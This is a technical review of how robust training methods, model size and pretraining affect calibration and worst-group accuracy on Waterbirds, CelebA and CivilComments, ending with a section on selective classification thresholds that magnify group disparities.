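Yang and colleagues report overall ECE for 19 algorithms on each dataset. They tried 16 random settings for each algorithm, kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy, and averaged three runs. The table comes from their experiments with known group labels, where they chose the settings on the test set, so the accuracies are somewhat optimistic. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then overall ECE, in percent.

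| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 / 12.9 | 62.6 / 3.3 | 63.7 / 8.1 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 / 7.0 | 89.7 / 7.9 | 72.5 / 12.0 |
| Resampling | 77.7 / 8.0 | 87.4 / 7.4 | 73.3 / 12.2 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 / 9.1 | 89.0 / 8.0 | 70.6 / 12.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0 / 7.1 | 90.4 / 8.9 | 69.6 / 16.6 |
| LISA (blends pairs of training examples) | 88.7 / 5.4 | 86.5 / 7.7 | 73.7 / 11.7 |
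| Focal loss (puts less weight on easy examples) | 71.6 / 6.9 | 59.1 / 3.2 | 62.0 / 6.7 |

The five robust methods all lowered ECE on Waterbirds and raised it on CelebA and CivilComments, as expected from the change of mix. The robust models assigned the rarer label too readily for the test mix, which lowered precision. Of the people ERM labelled blond, 76.4% were blond, compared with 61.5% for group DRO. For toxic comments, precision fell from 57.8% to 49.6%.

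In Yang and colleagues' tables, algorithms with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have a higher ECE, meaning worse calibration, on CelebA and CivilComments, but a lower ECE on Waterbirds. The rank correlations between ECE and worst-group accuracy across the 19 algorithms are +0.44, +0.19 and −0.63, respectively. The first two rise to +0.87 and +0.63 without LfF and LDAM, which combined low worst-group accuracy with an ECE above 20% on both CelebA and CivilComments. The tables therefore show a trade-off on those two datasets, where the correlation is positive. The paper instead reports a clear negative correlation and calls that a trade-off, although a negative correlation would mean that accuracy and calibration improve together. The paper's plots may cover more models than its tables, which could explain part of the difference.

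Overall ECE was also a poor guide for choosing a model. Yang and colleagues compared 14 criteria for deciding which version of a model to keep. Choosing the version with the lowest overall ECE lost the most worst-group accuracy relative to the best possible choice, an average of 17.9 points over 12 datasets. The loss was 11.0 points on Waterbirds, 20.5 on CelebA and 14.4 on CivilComments.

Focal loss, which emphasises difficult examples, had a lower ECE than ERM on all three datasets here, though only barely on CelebA. This suggests that emphasising difficult examples does not necessarily harm calibration, although *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) points out that emphasising easy ones has improved it in some settings. Calibration seems to depend less on which examples get more weight than on whether the weights change the mix of labels.

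None of these ECE figures is for a single group, so they are compatible with better calibration on blond men and worse calibration on men as a whole. The change of mix would produce this pattern, because a higher predicted probability of "blond" helps for the 180 blond men in the test set but is wrong for most of the other 7,535 men.

### ECE by identity on CivilComments

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, by Mokshit Surana, measured calibration for separate groups under ERM, reweighting and group DRO. Surana took 200,000 of the 1.8 million comments in CivilComments, 8% of them toxic, and used 160,000 for training and 20,000 each for validation and testing. He fine-tuned DistilBERT for two epochs with each method. The training groups combined the first identity named in a comment with the comment's label. ECE was measured on attribute groups, which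 avoids the problem of sorting examples by label.

With ERM, the classifier had an error rate of 5.35% and an overall ECE of 0.013. ECE was 0.010 on comments that named no identity (the "background" group) and between 0.029 and 0.134 higher on each of the eight identities. Surana reports the results for the other two methods as differences from background, so each group's ECE in the table is the sum of that difference and the background ECE. The chance column gives an estimate of the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show on a group of that size.

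| Comments naming | Test comments | Chance alone | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | 18,217 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Female | 566 | 0.03 | 0.039 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| Male | 506 | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.110 | 0.128 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.04 | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.110 |
| White | 276 | 0.05 | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
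| Black | 146 | 0.06 | 0.095 | 0.255 | 0.145 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.07 | 0.096 | 0.178 | 0.114 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.08 | 0.144 | 0.185 | 0.129 |

Reweighting raised ECE on every identity, and on comments naming white people it was 0.232 above background. Group DRO removed the differences between groups, to the extent that every interval for the difference included zero, but mainly by making calibration on the background worse. ECE also rose on seven of the eight identities, and the worst figure was 0.145, almost the same as ERM's 0.144. Comparing the models only by the differences between groups would therefore favor group DRO, even though it was badly calibrated on every group.

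Reweighting and group DRO both improved ranking, which they were partly meant to do. One common measure of bias is the chance that a toxic comment naming no identity scores higher than a harmless comment naming one. When the harmless comment named white people, this chance rose from 78.0% with ERM to 88.4% with reweighting and 86.6% with group DRO. Ranking can improve while calibration worsens because ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

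The scores of harmless comments changed in different ways under the two methods.

| Harmless comments naming | Method | Mean toxicity probability | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | ERM | 0.214 | 0.5% | 0% |
| White | Reweighting | 0.129 | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| White | Group DRO | 0.253 | 9.3% | 3.3% |
| Muslim | ERM | 0.147 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Muslim | Reweighting | 0.082 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
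| Muslim | Group DRO | 0.198 | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Gay or lesbian | ERM | 0.167 | 0% | 0% |
| Gay or lesbian | Reweighting | 0.076 | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Gay or lesbian | Group DRO | 0.189 | 3.2% | 2.1% |

Group DRO raised the scores of 68% to 76% of these comments, as a change of mix would. Reweighting lowered the mean score but moved the scores of a minority of comments close to 1, which looks more like memorisation. The weights were large enough for memorisation. With 18 groups (eight identities and the background, each with two labels), the formula gives a comment in a group of 100 the maximum weight of 50, while a harmless background comment gets less than 0.07.

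Error rates support this reading. If a model gives every comment a probability close to 0 or 1, its ECE is close to its error rate. On comments naming white people, the reweighted model had an ECE of 25.7% and an error rate 21.7 points above the background's, which probably puts the error rate at about 27%. Because the two figures are so close, the model must have been nearly certain about most of these comments. ERM made almost as many mistakes on them, with an error rate 19.9 points above the background's, but its ECE was only 8.7%.

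### Testing the study

Part of the ECE on a small group is due to chance. With 83 comments in 15 bins, most bins hold only a few, so the upward bias is large. The estimates in the table assume that 70% of the comments have a toxicity probability near 0.03 and that the rest are spread evenly over the other bins. This gives a mean probability of 0.18, close to the means for harmless comments above. For the 83 comments naming Jewish people, the expected ECE from chance alone is then about 0.08. It would be 0.06 if 80% of the comments had low scores and 0.13 if the scores were spread evenly over all the bins.

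Chance could therefore account for about half of the 0.144 and for most of ERM's ECE on comments naming Christians, women and men, but it cannot explain the reweighted model's 0.257 and 0.255.

All eight of Surana's bootstrap intervals for ERM exclude zero, but this is not conclusive. A bootstrap resamples the test comments, which adds more random variation to each bin and pushes ECE up again. For comments naming Black people, the estimated difference from background is 0.085, almost at the bottom of its interval of 0.077 to 0.180. Even a perfectly calibrated model would tend to have an interval above zero on a group this small. The intervals also leave out the variation between training runs.

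The figures for extreme scores are based on very few comments. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 183, 202 and 94 harmless comments, so 3.8% is seven comments and 2.1% is two. Over the three identities, 16 harmless comments scored above 0.99 with reweighting, 11 with group DRO and none with ERM. The difference between ERM and the two robust methods is probably real, but it is uncertain which robust method produces more of these extreme scores.

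Some of these mistakes may also be due to doubtful labels. One comment labeled harmless calls people "Nazi scum". ERM gave it 0.88 and both robust models gave it 0.99. Other mistakes are harder to attribute to the labels. A comment comparing how often police shoot white and Black people went from 0.68 with ERM to 0.99 with reweighting and 0.98 with group DRO.

Surana describes the ERM model as systematically overconfident on comments that name an identity. ECE cannot show this because it measures the size of calibration errors, not their direction, and the scores give little evidence that the model overestimates toxicity. If 183 of the 276 comments naming white people are harmless, about a third are toxic. The model scored a toxic comment in this group above a harmless one only 76.3% of the time. A calibrated classifier that ranked the comments this well would give the harmless ones an average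 toxicity probability of about 0.27, assuming its scores follow a bell curve within each label. ERM gave them an average of 0.214. Its probabilities for this group may well have been too low, which would make it overconfident when it answered "not toxic".

The figures are also inconsistent. The test groups add up to 20,644 comments, but the test set has 20,000, so some comments must count towards several identities. Group DRO's overall ECE of 0.134 is harder to explain, because it is higher than the 0.118 on the background. Overall ECE cannot exceed the weighted average over groups that do not overlap, so ECE on the remaining 1,783 comments would have to be at least about 0.30. But no identity has an ECE above 0.145. The overall and group figures probably come from different calculations or different versions of the model. Group DRO looks poorly calibrated either way, but these results are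 not reliable to three decimal places.

It is also doubtful whether this was a fair test of group DRO. The method is supposed to concentrate on the groups with the highest loss, but the background comments, which were already the majority, kept 83% of the group weight. Surana acknowledges this as a limitation.

### Why every fitted temperature was 1.0

The study fitted a temperature to each of the three models and obtained 1.0 every time, so temperature scaling changed nothing. This is plausible for ERM, which had an overall ECE of 0.013, but surprising for group DRO, which had an ECE ten times as high.

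An upward shift in the scores might explain it, since a temperature only rescales the log-odds and cannot subtract a constant from them. Suppose there are three kinds of comments, and a calibrated model's log-odds of "toxic" rise by 2 for all of them.

| Share of comments | Actually toxic | Probability after the shift | Probability after fitting a temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2% | 13% | 7% |
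| 8% | 35% | 80% | 87% |
| 4% | 85% | 98% | 99% |

The shift raises ECE from zero to 0.14, about the same as group DRO's. The best temperature, 0.72, lowers ECE only to 0.09. It makes the model more confident, which improves calibration on the large group of harmless comments but worsens it on the other two kinds of comments. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds would remove the error completely.

The shift therefore explains why a temperature could not repair the model, but not why the fitted value was exactly 1.0. Group DRO also produced some very extreme scores, which require a temperature above 1, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Alternatively, the search may have been too coarse. Surana tried a grid of values from 0.5 to 5.0 but did not give the step. With steps of 0.5, the search would also return 1.0 for the example above. A coarse grid or a fault in the fitting would be the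 simplest explanation for three identical results, especially since the reweighted model's near-certain mistakes should have pushed its temperature above 1.

The study concludes that no correction after training repairs these models. That conclusion is too broad, because the study tested only temperature scaling and separate decision thresholds for each identity. With ERM, the thresholds reduced the difference in error rate between comments naming white people and the background only from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and increased it from 9.3 to 11.2 points for comments naming Muslims. But thresholds cannot fix calibration, because they do not change probabilities. The study did not test Platt scaling, which is the obvious correction for a shift because it includes an offset. The correction applied after training can matter more than the training method, as Octadion and colleagues found for sets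 of possible labels meant to include the true one.

### When the model may decline to answer

Surana also measured error rates when the classifier answers only if its confidence is high. With ERM, the error rate fell from 5.35% on all comments to 2.41% on the most confident 90%, 1.26% on the most confident 80% and 0.75% on the most confident 70%. The benefit was smaller for comments naming white people. Their error rate was 19.9 points above the background's when the model answered every comment, and still 11.4 points above it when the model answered 70% of them. When Surana ranked comments within each group separately, this group's error rate stayed at 14% or more with every training method, whatever share of them the model answered.

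With reweighting, the error rate also fell as the model answered less often, but more slowly. With group DRO, it rose. Surana attributes this to the high ECE, but a high ECE alone would not have this effect. If a model's confidence were 10 points too high on every comment, the comments would still be ranked in the same order, so declining to answer on the lowest-ranked ones would help just as much.

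An upward shift can spoil the ranking of answers by confidence. In the three-part example, the calibrated model is most confident about the group in which 2% of comments are toxic, and it is right about 98% of that group. After the shift, it is most confident about the comments to which it gives a 98% probability of being toxic, and it is wrong about 15% of those. A user who kept only the most confident answers would then keep a less accurate group. The example does not reproduce the whole curve, because its error rate would fall before it rose.

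Surana considers the reweighted model the more defensible of the two robust models, partly because it still works with this kind of filter. That view is hard to accept for anyone who reads the model's probabilities as chances, because its ECE is above 0.25 on two identities. ERM was better calibrated than the reweighted model on every group in the study.

### Methods that aim at both goals

Few methods try to improve worst-group accuracy and calibration together. Shin, Na and colleagues, in *Improving Group-based Robustness and Calibration via Ordered Risk and Confidence Regularization*, add two penalties to training. One makes the groups' training losses follow a fixed order, based on how strongly the spurious correlation holds in each group, so that examples without the correlation take precedence. The other orders the groups' confidence. They report in their workshop abstract that other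 robust models still have large calibration errors and that their method improves both accuracy and calibration on synthetic and real data, but they give no figures there.

Ranking groups by confidence does not determine how confident the model should be on each one. Confidences of 70% and 90% rank two groups the same way as 98% and 99%, but at most one of these pairs can match the groups' accuracies. Any improvement in calibration would have to come from the strength of the penalties as well as the ranking.

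Evidential alignment, the method proposed by Ye and colleagues, estimates how much evidence lies behind each probability. The last layer produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes. The probability of class $k$ and the uncertainty $u$ are

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j + 1)$$

With evidence of 8 for "landbird" and 0 for "waterbird", the probability of "landbird" is 90% and the uncertainty is 0.20. With evidence of 80 and 8, the probability is still 90% but the uncertainty is only 0.02. Training penalizes large evidence values, which could in principle keep a network from becoming extremely confident about a waterbird on land.

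The second stage retrains the last layer on half of the validation set, drawing equally from each class. Correctly classified examples have a weight of 1 and misclassified ones have a weight of $u$. Because $u$ can never exceed 1, a mistake never has more weight than a correct answer by their formula, although Ye and colleagues say that it gives more weight to misclassified examples. A mistake made with a lot of evidence has almost no weight; in the example with evidence of 80 and 8, it would have 2% of the weight of a correct answer.

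The method nevertheless raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 84.4% on CelebA and from 57.4% to 80.2% on CivilComments, without using group labels. Much of the gain on Waterbirds may come from the validation data. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and 133 on water, and its landbirds are also split evenly between land and water, so drawing equally from the two classes balances all four groups. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women, so the same procedure does not balance its groups.

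Ye and colleagues call the second stage "evidential calibration", but they use "calibration" to mean retraining the last layer. They measure worst-group accuracy and its gap from average accuracy, but not ECE. On Waterbirds, a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% limits overconfidence on any group to 7.8 points, compared with 27.4 for the ERM model. On CelebA, the limit falls from 52.8 to 15.6 points. These limits don't show how underconfident the model is, or how well calibrated it is on larger groups such as all men.

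## Whether larger models and better pretraining narrow the gap

No published study appears to have directly tested whether larger models or better pretraining narrow the gap on Waterbirds, CelebA or CivilComments, either with ordinary networks or with models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with captions. A direct test would compare ECE and signed gaps on the worst group across networks that do the same task and differ only in size or only in pretraining data. Each network would first get the same recalibration on held-out data with the same mix of groups. Most of the evidence concerns worst-group accuracy and suggests that pretraining data matters more than size, but accuracy alone rarely shows whether the gap has narrowed.

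Models of different sizes have to be recalibrated the same way because a larger network may be more confident on every example. A single temperature could remove that difference, which has nothing to do with minority groups.

### The closest measurements

Hansen and colleagues tested two CelebA networks with worst-group ECEs of 2.8% and 6.9%, but the networks differ in architecture and training length as well as pretraining. Octadion and colleagues compared four pretrained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, but measured how often a set of possible labels contained the right one, not whether the probabilities were accurate.

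*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compares models of several sizes after the same temperature scaling, but it measures how well their probabilities match the spread of answers from human annotators, not how overconfident they are on minority groups. Whether the calibration gap grew or shrank with model size depended on the dataset. On one part of ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that many people labelled, the gap grew from 0.045 to 0.050 and then 0.053. On another part it shrank, from 0.134 for DistilBERT to 0.119 for BERT-base and 0.074 for BERT-large, although all three models were right only 50% to 53% of the time on a three-way choice. On images it rose from 0.002 to 0.003.

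*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) examines calibration over whole test sets and finds that the source and amount of training data made the most difference. Before temperature scaling, CLIP models trained on the LAION-80M dataset were clearly worse calibrated than standard models. After scaling, CLIP models were better calibrated than other networks. This is evidence that pretraining affects calibration in general, but it doesn't show whether the models are calibrated on minority groups, such as waterbirds over land.

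### Why higher accuracy need not mean a smaller gap

When a group's accuracy rises, the signed gap narrows only if confidence on that group rises by less. The next table gives an example of each outcome. In these examples, minority images make up 5% of the held-out data, each network has the same confidence on every image, and temperature scaling has set that confidence equal to the network's overall accuracy.

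| Network | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Fitted confidence | Minority gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 50% | 88.0% | +38.0 points |
| Large, mostly better on the minority | 94% | 70% | 92.8% | +22.8 points |
| Large, mostly better on the majority | 98% | 54% | 95.8% | +41.8 points |

Both large networks have higher worst-group accuracy than the small one. In the last row, however, accuracy rose by 8 points for the majority and only 4 for the minority. Overall accuracy therefore rose by 7.8 points, recalibration raised confidence by the same amount, and the minority's gap widened by 3.8 points. A study that reported only worst-group accuracy would show an improvement and miss the wider gap.

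Real networks may be less confident on images where the background and the bird disagree, but checking this requires measuring their confidence. If the last network's confidence were 15 points lower on the minority, its gap would be about 27 points, smaller than the small network's.

Calibration sometimes gets worse as accuracy improves. In the 2024 study of CLIP, fine-tuning consistently raised accuracy but also raised calibration error on every test set.

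How large would a rise in accuracy have to be to settle the matter alone? With two classes, a group with accuracy $a$ has a gap between $0.5-a$ and $1-a$, a range 50 points wide. If another network has accuracy $a'$ on the group, its gap is certain to be smaller only when

$$1-a' < 0.5-a, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a'-a > 0.5$$

If the small network's confidence on the group is unknown, accuracy has to rise by more than 50 points to guarantee a narrower gap. But if the network is known to be 85% confident on the group, confidence can rise by at most 15 points, so any larger gain in accuracy must narrow the gap.

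### Two opposite findings on size

In their 2020 paper on overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on minority groups. A model is overparameterised when it is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. On CelebA, they widened a small ResNet from a width of 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group, and the widest ones misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 features. Among models large enough to fit all the training images, the lowest was 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew on both datasets.

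Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reported in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that larger models did not hurt worst-group performance and sometimes improved it. They varied the depth and width of several families of networks and trained each until it fitted nearly all its training data. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. On CelebA, size made no clear difference, and networks trained from random weights neither improved nor got worse with size.

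The two studies differ in what they minimised and in what they enlarged.

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Reweighted, so that every group counts equally | ERM |
| What grows on Waterbirds | The number of random features computed from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 | The pretrained network itself |
| What grows on CelebA | The width of a ResNet-10 | Depth or width of several network families |
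| Larger models on Waterbirds | Higher worst-group error | Lower worst-group error if pretrained |
| Larger models on CelebA | Higher worst-group error | Little change |

The training objective probably explains most of the conflict. A small model can't fit every minority image, so the heavy weights on those images force it to use the bird. A large model can memorise them and go back to using the background. ERM never gave the minority that extra weight, so increasing the model's size can't remove its benefit. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM had a high worst-group error at every size.

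Pham and colleagues also repeated the 2020 set-up with ERM in place of reweighting. Worst-group error on Waterbirds then fell as they added features, and levelled off at around 50% beyond 1,000 features. Increasing model size no longer raised the error, but the large ERM models still did much worse than the small reweighted model, which had a worst-group error of 26.6%.

Larger models don't always do worse under reweighting. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulated data, with 3,000 examples and 90% of them in majority groups, the best worst-group error was 28.5% for a small model and about 55% for very large ones. But when they made the groups equally large, or replaced the spurious feature with noise, the largest models did best. Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) say in *Importance Tempering* that their results refute the idea that overparameterisation makes networks rely on spurious features. During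 training, they multiply each group's logits by its own factor. A factor of one half for the minority requires a network to reach twice the margin on those examples, and this raised worst-group accuracy even in larger models.

"Refute" seems too strong, since the 2020 paper had already found that large models do well on the worst group if researchers discard most of the majority examples. Both papers show that the harm depends on how a large model is trained. The method of Lu and colleagues may not improve calibration, because it enforces larger margins on the minority and so could raise both accuracy and confidence there.

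In the 2020 experiments, average accuracy rose with model size while worst-group accuracy fell. If recalibration matched each model's confidence to its average accuracy, and confidence were equal across groups, the gap would have widened. Accuracy alone gives weaker limits. On CelebA, the narrowest network was overconfident on its worst group by at most 25.6 points, and the widest ones by at least 10.

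The Waterbirds result for pretrained networks suggests the opposite. Pham and colleagues report that worst-group error is "approximately 18.39%" lower for a ResNet-152 than for a ResNet-18, which could mean percentage points or a relative reduction. If it means points, the ResNet-152 has the smaller gap unless it is at least 18 points more confident on the worst group. A ResNet-18 trained to convergence is probably already more than 82% confident there, which leaves too little room for such an increase. A relative reduction from an error of 60%, close to what they report for ERM on Waterbirds, would be only 11 points. Under either reading, the argument applies only before recalibration, because a fitted temperature could lower one network's confidence more than the other's.

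### Size together with class balance

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only when the classes were balanced in a way that suited the dataset. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, so discarding landbirds until the classes are equal cuts the 184 landbirds over water to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls. In CelebA, blond men are the only small group and belong to the smaller class, so discarding non-blond people keeps all the blond men and increases their share of the data.

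The alternative is to show the smaller class more often or give it more weight. On CelebA and CivilComments, both methods made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, which LaBonte and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the repeated minority examples. They trained their main Waterbirds network to an average loss of about $10^{-4}$, or a probability of about 99.99% for the correct label of a typical training image. Shorter training might well change how worst-group accuracy varies with model size, and would probably change the network's confidence too.

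In *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, a Georgia Tech master's thesis from December 2025, Zhang connects these findings with last-layer retraining and concludes that retraining works mainly because the held-out data have a better balance of groups. The supporting experiments are in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), which Zhang co-wrote. Retraining did not improve on ERM when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the balance was better.

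Hill and colleagues used ResNet-50 for both image datasets and BERT-Base for both text datasets, so we can't tell from their results whether retraining helps large networks more than small ones. Their results still matter when comparing sizes, because balancing shifts the scores in a way that temperature scaling can't undo. A large network trained on balanced data and a small one trained on the original data would therefore differ in calibration even if size had no effect.

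### CLIP-style models used without fine-tuning

A CLIP-style model can classify images without training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares each image with short descriptions of the classes, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and picks the closest. Because the model was not trained on the Waterbirds training set, any link it makes between water and waterbirds comes from its pretraining data.

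*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports accuracy by group for four CLIP models with different vision transformers. "Calibration" in its title means removing the influence of the background, not making probabilities accurate. As before, the last column of the table below roughly estimates the gap as average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy.

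| CLIP model | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Average | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.5% | 34.6% | 59.0% | 94.4% | 64.9% | +30.3 points |
| B | 95.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 86.0% | 77.2% | +26.3 points |
| C | 95.3% | 52.5% | 71.0% | 92.5% | 75.7% | +23.1 points |
| D | 96.3% | 71.7% | 41.3% | 68.9% | 77.6% | +36.3 points |

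Model D has the highest average accuracy and the largest estimated gap. The worst group is landbirds on water for models A and C, and waterbirds on land for B and D, so a comparison that tracked only waterbirds on land would miss the worst group for A and C. Models A and D have accuracy below 50% on their worst groups. Because confidence in a two-class prediction is always at least 50%, they are at least 15.4 and 8.7 points overconfident there, respectively, at any temperature.

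In one comparison in *SAGE*, two CLIP models both averaged 92.7% accuracy on Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy was 48.4% for the one with a ResNet-50 and 23.5% for the one with a vision transformer. If both models had the same confidence on every group, their worst-group gaps between confidence and accuracy would differ by about 25 points.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest study of model size. It tested 194 zero-shot models, ranging from 63 million parameters (about the size of a ResNet-152) to 3.6 billion. Across all the models, parameter count had a rank correlation of 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA. But larger models are often trained on more or better data, so the study also compared models that differed only in the size of the vision transformer.

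The benefit disappeared in these matched comparisons. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.63 points on average. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose in 10 comparisons and fell in 16, with an average change of −0.56 points. That is a difference of one photograph if the worst group is the 180 blond men in the standard test set. The 26 comparisons count every pair of sizes within only 11 sets of models. Comparing just the smallest and largest model in each set gives 3 rises and 8 falls.

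On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model, the average change was −4.22 points, though results rose about as often as they fell. *From What to How* (2025) reports that larger CLIP models were consistently better at separating images of an ImageNet class from misleading lookalikes, but this measures ranking rather than calibration.

Training data made a larger difference. Models trained on a filtered set of about a billion image-caption pairs (DataComp-1B) averaged 81.1% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, against 52.7% for those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size (CommonPool-1B). The models differ in other ways too, and those trained on the filtered set were 23 points more accurate on ImageNet, so the filtered data seem to have improved recognition in general. Sarridis and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy for CelebA, not the average,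 so even a rough estimate of the gap is impossible. But confidence cannot exceed 100%, so worst-group accuracy still limits how overconfident a model can be. In the matched sets it was between 78.9% and 87.6%, so none of these models can be more than about 21 points overconfident on its worst group. The same limit is 58.9 points for the ERM network that classified 41.1% of blond men correctly.

### Pretraining data and method

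As part of their benchmark of training methods, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned image networks from different starting weights for Waterbirds but not for CelebA. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million labelled images, ImageNet-21K has 14 million, and SWAG has 3.6 billion Instagram photographs with hashtags as labels. DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins are self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The two ERM columns differ in whether the researchers used group labels to choose the training settings, which they did for the last column.

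| Network | Pretraining | ERM, with group labels | ERM, without | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, labels | 76.5% | 67.0% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K, labels | 74.5% | 74.5% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, DINO | 72.9% | 72.9% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, SimCLR | 70.1% | 70.1% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, Barlow Twins | 67.3% | 67.3% | 88.3% |
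| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K, labels | 51.2% | 49.4% | 80.4% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K, labels | 69.9% | 69.9% | 87.2% |
| ViT-B | SWAG, hashtags | 82.7% | 82.7% | 87.5% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K, DINO | 63.9% | 63.9% | 90.2% |
| ViT-B | LAION-2B, CLIP | 39.6% | 45.2% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B | OpenAI's 400 million pairs, CLIP | 40.4% | 26.5% | 78.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining sets raise worst-group accuracy. The vision transformer (ViT-B) results support this, as accuracy rose from 51.2% to 69.9% and then 82.7%. The ResNet-50 results support it much less, because moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K changed accuracy by −2.0 or +7.5 points, depending on how they chose the settings. In the main benchmark, ERM on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The number of images also can't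 be the whole explanation, because the CLIP networks were pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of image-caption pairs and did worst of all after fine-tuning.

They also conclude that supervised pretraining usually beats self-supervised pretraining. On Waterbirds, this held for the ResNet-50 only when group labels were used to choose the settings. Without them, the supervised network had the lowest accuracy of the four trained on ImageNet-1K. For the vision transformer, DINO beat supervised pretraining on the same images by more than 12 points.

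Last-layer retraining shrinks the advantage of better pretraining. Switching from ImageNet-1K to SWAG pretraining added 31.5 points with ERM but only 7.1 points after retraining. The ImageNet-1K network must therefore have had useful bird features that its original last layer did not use well. When the last layer can be retrained on balanced data, the choice of pretraining set may affect the gap less than it does with ERM.

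In one comparison of pretraining, accuracy alone is enough to show a smaller gap. When settings were chosen without group labels, the vision transformer that started from OpenAI's CLIP weights had a worst-group accuracy of 26.5%, so it was at least 23.5 points overconfident on that group. The vision transformer that started from SWAG weights was at most 17.3 points overconfident on its worst group. Temperature scaling could not reverse that order. But when settings were chosen using group labels, the CLIP network's worst-group accuracy was 40.4%, and the two ranges overlap, so accuracy alone no longer shows which network was more overconfident.

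On CivilComments, the closest comparison of model sizes is between BERT and DistilBERT, a compressed version with 40% fewer parameters. With settings chosen without group labels, ERM gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of 65.6% and DistilBERT 51.8%, but after last-layer retraining the difference was only 0.6 points. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and was pretrained on far more text, but it reached only 61.0% with ERM. GPT-2 reached 14.7%. Because a two-class classifier's confidence in its prediction is at least 50%, GPT-2 was overconfident by at least 35.3 points on its worst group, compared with at most 34.4 points for BERT.

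## What happens when decisions rest on one confidence threshold

People who use a classifier often compare its confidence with a threshold. A moderation system might act on a toxicity prediction only when the classifier is at least 95% confident, and send every other comment to a person. Researchers call this selective classification, or abstention. Conformal prediction also uses a threshold, but to decide which labels go into a set. The threshold is chosen so that the sets contain the true label at a stated rate, such as 90%. A clear photograph might get the set "landbird" and a doubtful one "landbird or waterbird".

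Both methods usually apply the same threshold to every group. They protect users from low-confidence errors, but errors on minority groups tend to be made with high confidence, because the classifier can give more weight to the background than to the bird.

In work on abstention, "coverage" means the share of inputs the classifier answers, while in conformal prediction it means the share of prediction sets that contain the true label. Below, it has only the second meaning.

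### How confident errors pass the threshold

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, describe abstention with a signed margin. If a two-class network gives its predicted label the probability $p$, the size of the margin is $\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50% confidence, 1 at 88% and 2 at 98%. The margin is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. With a threshold $\tau$, the classifier abstains when the margin lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(t)$ is the fraction of examples with a margin of at most $t$, the accuracy of the remaining answers is

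$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}$$

Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution with mean 2 in a majority group and mean −0.25 in a minority group, both with a standard deviation of 1. The minority makes up 5% of the images.

| Minimum confidence | Images answered | Overall accuracy | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Minority's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
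| None | 100% | 94.8% | 97.7% | 40.1% | 58% |
| 88% | 82% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 31.8% | 90% |
| 98% | 48% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 23.4% | 99% |

The threshold works very well when judged by overall accuracy. It removes nearly all errors on the majority group, but the answers it keeps on the minority group are less accurate than they were without it, because the most confident answers on that group are mostly wrong.

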